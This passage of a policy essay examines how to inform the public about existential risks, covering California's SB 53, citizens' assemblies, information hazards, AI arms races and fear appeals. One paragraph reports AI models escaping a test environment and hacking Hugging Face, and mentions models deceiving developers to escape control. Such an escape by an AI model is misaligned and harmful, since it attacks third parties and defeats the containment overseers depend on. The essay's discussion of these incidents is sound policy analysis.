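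Honesty can therefore be a disadvantage in the short term, which matters if there is only one chance to act. For a danger that lasts decades and needs many warnings, keeping people's trust is probably more important. The research supports the approach that the space agencies took with 2024 YR4, which was to publish the estimated probability of impact and explain why it would change. This approach is harder to apply to AI, where an honest estimate might range from below 1% to above 10% and nobody knows when better observations will narrow it.

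### What the public can see about AI

Companies hold most of the relevant facts about AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose some of them. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Information | When developers or officials provide it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Reviewed at least once a year | Anyone, with redactions |
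| Report on a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | By the time of release | Anyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | Usually every three months | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, who may pass it to lawmakers and the federal government |
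| Anonymised summary of incidents | Every year from 2027 | Anyone |

The public can therefore read what a company promises but not its incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. Members of the public can also submit incident reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, though few would know of an incident to report.

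Published promises have already helped outsiders check whether a company keeps them. In its framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Because the framework is public, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could compare it with the company's reports on later models, including GPT-6 Astra. It found no tiers in any of the reports. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI is confident it complies with the law. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

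Incident reporting has worked less well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet, where they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require that somebody has already been hurt, or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

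SB 53 would therefore not have required even a confidential report of one of the best-known AI incidents so far. The public learned of it from the company. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Relying on companies to volunteer such information is risky. In research described by the Mountain View Voice, only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

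New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with the laws of California and Illinois as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A shorter deadline helps officials respond but doesn't give the public access to the reports.

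In *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 after a year, Ziosi (2026) regards disclosure as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and wants California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Near misses are especially valuable because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Aviation has a precedent in NASA, which since 1976 has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, removed the names and published them in a searchable public database. California's yearly summaries could do something similar if they described what happened in each case, but a bare count of incidents would be of little use.

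### Asking a cross-section of the public

A citizens' assembly is a small group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. Organisers pay the members to study an issue thoroughly, by hearing and questioning experts, and then to agree on recommendations.

France tried this after protests forced its government to abandon a planned fuel tax increase in 2018. From October 2019, the Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people to find fair ways of cutting the country's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals, which included compulsory renovation of badly insulated homes but not a higher carbon tax. Months of expert evidence had evidently not persuaded them that a higher tax was fair or acceptable, which was useful for the government to know after abandoning its own increase.

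The government adopted many of the ideas in weaker form. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. When they met again, they rated how well the government had taken up their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10. Politicians can learn from an assembly what informed citizens would accept, but they don't have to act on it. An assembly also does little to inform the millions of people who weren't chosen, unless the press follows it closely.

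### Covering several threats at once

Advice to households already covers many threats because it deals with consequences rather than causes. Stored water is useful after a cyberattack, an earthquake or a bombing. But a week's supplies would cover little of a nuclear winter that stopped food production for four or five years. In the most severe catastrophes, household stocks can only give governments time to distribute food from elsewhere.

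A risk register could compare all the threats if it covered a longer period. On Britain's five-year scale, Ord's estimate of the total risk would fall in the second-lowest of the five likelihood bands, and the superforecasters' estimate would fall in the lowest, which covers everything below 0.2%. A public table covering a century, with a range for each threat and for the total, would be a better basis for debate than the Clock.

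The Torino scale, which rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by probability and severity, would not suit every threat, even though both matter for all of them. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and different teams get nearly the same answer. NASA's highest estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was 3.1%, and ESA's was 2.8%. Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300, and a single rating would hide that disagreement.

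A single disclosure report on a new AI model could be useful to officials working on several threats, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with biological and nuclear weapons. The report would not cover natural pandemics or a war that started without AI.

An assembly may be the best way to ask the public how much to spend on each threat, because the answer depends on values as well as probabilities. Its members could work from a register covering a century and see how their answer changes between high and low estimates. Asking them to choose between complete budgets, as Elga and colleagues advise for decision makers, might keep them from spreading the money too evenly.

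## How informing the public could increase risk

A public warning reaches people who might misuse it as well as people who might act on it sensibly. It can also turn out to be wrong, start a political quarrel or leave its audience feeling helpless. Some of these dangers are well documented and others are mostly conjecture. Few of them are good reasons to withhold information from the public, but several affect what campaigners should say.

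### Dangerous knowledge

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, points out in *Information Hazards* (2011) that such risks are often subtler than physical threats, so people easily overlook them.

*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's definitions, distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a "data hazard" because the details are dangerous. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that is enough to create a risk without the details. An "attention hazard" comes from drawing attention to something that is already known.

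Attention hazards, in which publicity points attackers to a threat, matter most for public campaigns because these rarely contain technical details. A would-be attacker has countless schemes to choose from, most of them useless, and experts who publicly worry about one of them make the choice easier. This has happened at least once, according to a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. In the memo, which the journalist Alan Cullison later published, al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then began work on anthrax but never managed an attack with it because it lacked the skill, which AI might now supply.

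Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one.

Most of what voters need to know is fairly safe to tell them. Someone can explain that an engineered pandemic could kill billions, and that companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA, without naming a pathogen or a laboratory method. The difficult cases are those where people must know about a specific weakness to fix it.

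### The dispute over cryptography

One such case, in late 2026, involved AI. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and were not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and urged everyone to move faster to newer encryption standards that don't share them.

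In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using AI, because neither affected any system in use. It seems sensible to publish results that nobody can exploit yet and withhold those that somebody might.

Whether to slow the research itself was a harder question. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had been secretly trying to slow AI down. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

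The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing discovery. Cryptography is strong largely because many people have openly tried to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies, which cited her article, also have a commercial interest in continuing, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

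Secrecy about a hidden weakness is useful mainly because it gains time for repairs. Suppose, for example, that rivals have a 2% chance each month of finding the weakness by themselves. They would then have an 11% chance of finding it before the old encryption is replaced if that work takes six months, and a 70% chance if it takes five years. The companies have brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

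Goldwasser is probably right that a pause would not stop rivals permanently, but a delay could still help while repairs are under way. How much it would help depends on how far ahead the American companies are, which outsiders can't easily judge. The argument for open research also applies less well to biology, because nobody can replace the human immune system the way engineers can replace a broken encryption standard, even though replacing a standard is slow and very expensive.

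Partial disclosure can also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades while the government said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Both messages could be true, because a weakness that is harmless today can still need years of work to remove. Explaining this on the first day would have helped.

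### Faster races

Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity is also saying that it could become extremely powerful, and investors and generals may focus more on the power than on the danger.

Warnings about dangerous technologies have started races to build them. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American effort that produced one, while Germany never came close. The letter was private, so people who warn officials privately also run this risk.

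AI has a similar history on a smaller scale. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference Yudkowsky had helped set up.

In both cases, a few influential people heard about a technology that was still obscure. AI is no longer obscure, and its sales and abilities probably attract far more money than warnings do. But warnings and sales pitches still overlap. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes companies trying to convince investors of their growth and governments of their safety at the same time. OpenAI's announcement that a model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity was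 a warning, but an investor could read it as a sales pitch. Governments can react in the same way. During the encryption scare, according to Caputo and colleagues, the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, asked the companies to act responsibly and also promised to ensure "America's leadership" in the technology.

Publicity could make a government either more or less willing to race. Suppose a government values winning a race, compared with losing it, at 20 units, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Racing at full speed raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth 10 units, so racing is worthwhile if it adds less than 10 points to the chance of catastrophe. If publicity convinces the government that the prize is worth 40 units, that limit rises to 20 points. A warning that raised its estimate of the added danger from 5 points to 15 would stop it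 from racing for the smaller prize but not for the larger one.

Campaigners can't do much about how impressive AI looks. But they can stress that a system nobody controls wouldn't benefit the country that built it, which is a reason for both sides to slow down. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials interpret the message that way.

### Warnings that come too early or prove wrong

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. This did not happen, and opponents of environmental policy have quoted the prediction ever since. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics who had called the warning a publicity stunt felt vindicated.

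Some critics have already said that claims about existential risk from AI sound "closer to a religion than research", according to a *Washington Post* piece cited in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk.

Audiences also tend to forget the conditions attached to a warning. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two well-known publications for asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. One, *AI 2027*, is a scenario with two endings, and people keep control in one of them. The other, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its condition in the title and gives no firm date. If 2035 arrives without a disaster, many people will probably remember both as failed predictions.

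A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of such a decade is 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. Afterwards, they should still give the 1% figure a 48% chance of being right. Few voters reason like this, and a politician who used up political influence on the issue may just feel foolish.

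A warning that helps prevent harm can later look like a false alarm. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent huge sums fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

Campaigners still need not wait until they are certain, since an early warning gives people more time to act. But they have reason to give a range of probabilities rather than name a year, and to say in advance which events would make the danger look smaller. The research on vaccine communication suggests that admitting weaknesses can make a message less persuasive now but protect trust later. AI has also advanced so much since 2023 that people are unlikely to dismiss the whole subject, even if the most dramatic forecasts fail.

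### Polarisation

Publicity can turn a shared problem into a partisan issue. In the late 1990s, about equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told the pollster Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the gap was more than 30 percentage points. Over that decade the issue became far better known, Democratic politicians became its most prominent advocates, and fossil fuel companies and conservative groups paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science. People who don't follow politics closely often take their view of a technical subject from leaders they already trust.

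More information does not necessarily reduce disagreement about a risk. Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans and reported in 2012 that those with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were the most divided by cultural outlook over the danger from climate change. Knowledgeable people may be better at finding reasons for what their side believes.

The division is visible in Britain too, even though its main parties passed a climate law together. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 survey that asked people whether climate change or Covid-19 was the bigger threat to the world. Each step towards the liberal end of a seven-point political scale raised the odds of choosing climate change by 24%, after allowing for views on climate science and policy. Moving from one end of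 the scale to the other multiplied the odds by about 3.6.

AI may be starting to divide people in the same way, since concern about extinction has risen among American liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. If it does, AI rules that only one party supports could disappear after the next election. But politicians don't yet divide along party lines over AI, as the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws showed. Campaigners could try to keep it that way by recruiting speakers from both parties and avoiding demands unrelated to the danger. Even if campaigners stayed silent, an industry that opposes regulation could make AI a party issue.

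### Whether one worry displaces another

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so concern about one threat falls when another becomes prominent. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If the hypothesis is right, a campaign about AI could make people care less about pandemics or climate change, and might reduce total existential risk only slightly, or even increase it.

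Early evidence gave the idea some support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. After Japan's earthquake and nuclear accident in 2011, people who became more worried about some threats became less worried about others.

Covid-19 was a much harder test, because it affected nearly everyone at once. Evensen and colleagues surveyed British adults in April 2019 and questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents' ratings of the seriousness of climate change had not changed significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families, fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.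 When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

What people talked about changed far more. The share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less material on climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires and then fell again.

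In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not. Their conclusion fits both earlier results: people seem to have a finite pool of attention, but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Worry about one threat does not always displace worry about another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a study that found a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and another that found an increase in several European countries. In their own 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians, 49% were worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years, although 52% said the war had completely changed their lives. Without a survey from before the war, it is unclear whether the 49% is a fall or a rise, but it shows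 that many people can worry about both the war and the climate.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Worry about newer or less familiar dangers, such as engineered pandemics, might be easier to displace. Public attention matters as well as worry, because politicians have little reason to act on a threat that people worry about but never discuss.

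### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of campaigns about human extinction from AI often make the narrower complaint that these campaigns distract people from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. They say this suits companies that would rather discuss a distant danger than a present one. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm.

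Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

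The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as intended. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, the headlines may have distracted people from immediate harms, whose perceived impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment did not find this drop again. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

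Fear of one AI danger may therefore make others more believable. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay discussing the experiments, argues that this is the normal pattern. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading a few headlines. The experiments are good evidence that extinction stories don't make people indifferent to present harms, but they don't rule out the possibility that such stories divert hearings or research money from those harms.

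These results are mostly reassuring for anyone who wants to warn about several existential threats together. Hearing about AI probably won't make people less afraid of nuclear war. The greater danger is that listing many threats weakens support for what the message asks for. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe survey experiments in which Europeans supported climate policies less when the message also mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression. A combined message makes most sense when it asks for something that reduces several risks, such as emergency food reserves. A campaign for one law on AI testing would probably do better to mention only AI.

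### Impatience

Believing that extinction is likely could also make people care less about the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use an economic model to argue that acknowledging a greater danger gives people less reason to invest in avoiding it.

Their argument concerns the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. Let M be the yearly chance of human extinction and m a person's yearly chance of dying from other causes. People who care only about themselves enjoy next year's benefit only if they escape both, so their discount factor is

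(1 − M)(1 − m)

Now suppose they care equally about their descendants, and that b is the yearly birth rate. The discount factor becomes

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms multiply to 1, leaving 1 − M. Children make up for the risk of one's own death because they can enjoy whatever their parents leave behind, but nothing makes up for extinction, since it removes the children too.

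Suppose a government could spend 40 units today on a project that brings benefits worth 100 units in 50 years, and that it discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

| Belief about the yearly risk of extinction | Value today of the benefits | Is the project worth 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | Yes |
| 2% | 36 | No |
| 2%, but the project would immediately cut it to 0.5% | 78 | Yes |

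A campaign that only raised the government's estimate from 0.1% to 2% would turn a good investment into a bad one. In the last row, the government's estimate is also 2%, but it thinks it can reduce the danger, and the project is worthwhile again even before counting the value of survival. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this exception and think people will accept the cost of prevention only if someone convinces them that a particular measure will work.

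The model derives how people discount the future but does not include the decision to invest in prevention, so the paradox that informing the public could increase risk is an inference from it. That inference is strongest for projects whose benefits come slowly. It is weaker for measures that reduce this year's risk, which include much of what campaigners ask for, because their main benefit comes at once. In Thorstad's simple model, halving the present risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low.

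The effect is also small at moderate levels of risk. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. Growiec and Prettner mention that economists typically discount the future by around 5% a year in models of whole economies, and that people in experiments discount it by 33% on average. Adding 0.18 percentage points to either rate would hardly matter. But someone who thinks there is an even chance of extinction within ten years would add almost 7 points, more than doubling the 5% rate. Impatience is therefore a more serious worry for the most alarming messages.

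A little evidence comes from real behaviour. The economist Joel Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans had saved less when the Doomsday Clock stood closer to midnight. The Clock had moved only eleven times by then, and many other things affect saving, so the finding is suggestive at most.

### Fear and the sense that action is possible

Psychologists reach a similar conclusion about fear. In Kim Witte's 1992 model, people who hear a frightening message judge how bad the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

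Fear appeals work on average. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants in total. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired.

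That research is a strong reply to the claim that fear always paralyses people, but most of it concerned matters such as smoking or vaccination, where people can protect themselves. Nobody can protect themselves from a nuclear war by changing a habit, and people who watched *The Day After* felt less able to make a difference afterwards. Many young people already seem fatalistic about the climate. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed.

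People may still support government action when they can do little themselves. *Credible Threat*, a survey study of attitudes to Covid-19 and climate change, found that people who felt more threatened by either were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce the risk, after allowing for how effective they thought action would be. This is a correlation, and supporting research is easy, but it suggests that fear can lead to political support even when people have little confidence in what they can do themselves.

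A campaign can reduce the danger of fatalism by pairing every warning with a specific, believable measure. Exaggerating what the measure would achieve might help for a while, but it would bring back the problem of lost credibility.

### Emergency powers

Warnings could also frighten the public into accepting measures that it would normally reject, and governments may keep their new powers after the danger has passed. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the chance that a response does harm "response risk" and think that existential risk research has largely ignored it.

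Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments answer a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. Forty-five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. Nuclear weapons led to a more lasting change. The threat of sudden war served to justify giving the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack, as well as military secrecy that weakened democratic control and did little to stop the weapons from spreading.

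A study of natural disasters found that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. The provisions may not have caused the additional deaths, since governments probably use more of them in disasters that are worse in ways the researchers could not measure.

People could use fear of extinction to justify almost anything, because no other harm seems as large. Cremer and Kemp's main example is another proposal by Bostrom, who argued that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that only worldwide surveillance could prevent it. In one version, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones to stop a suspect. Bostrom was exploring what such an invention would require and did not claim that it will exist. Cremer and Kemp reply that aspiring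 autocrats would ignore those caveats, and that banning a dangerous technology might be safer than watching everyone who could use it.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is democratic control. Decisions about humanity's future affect everyone, so everyone has a claim to take part. Groups with varied knowledge and outlooks may also make better judgements than a small set of similar experts. Voters can also block dangerous plans, because they are unlikely to accept one that might kill many of them. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine major proposals, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them.

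The argument about better judgement is the weakest of these. It relies partly on a mathematical result about diverse groups whose relevance to real democracies is disputed. Elected politicians may also apply very little restraint when their voters are afraid, as when the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. An assembly that spends months hearing evidence would probably resist panic better, but it could not respond to an emergency within days.

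Even so, Cremer and Kemp's examples are a poor argument for telling the public less. Nuclear policy fell outside democratic control largely because officials kept it secret. Secrecy is also a problem in the cryptography dispute, where VandeHei likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Officials have good reason to hide a weakness that attackers could exploit, but much less reason to hide which powers they are using, on whose authority and for how long.

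Expiry dates can help only if somebody outside the agencies can judge whether a power is still needed. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then renewed most of them. The government stretched one of those powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public did not learn the extent of this until Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013.
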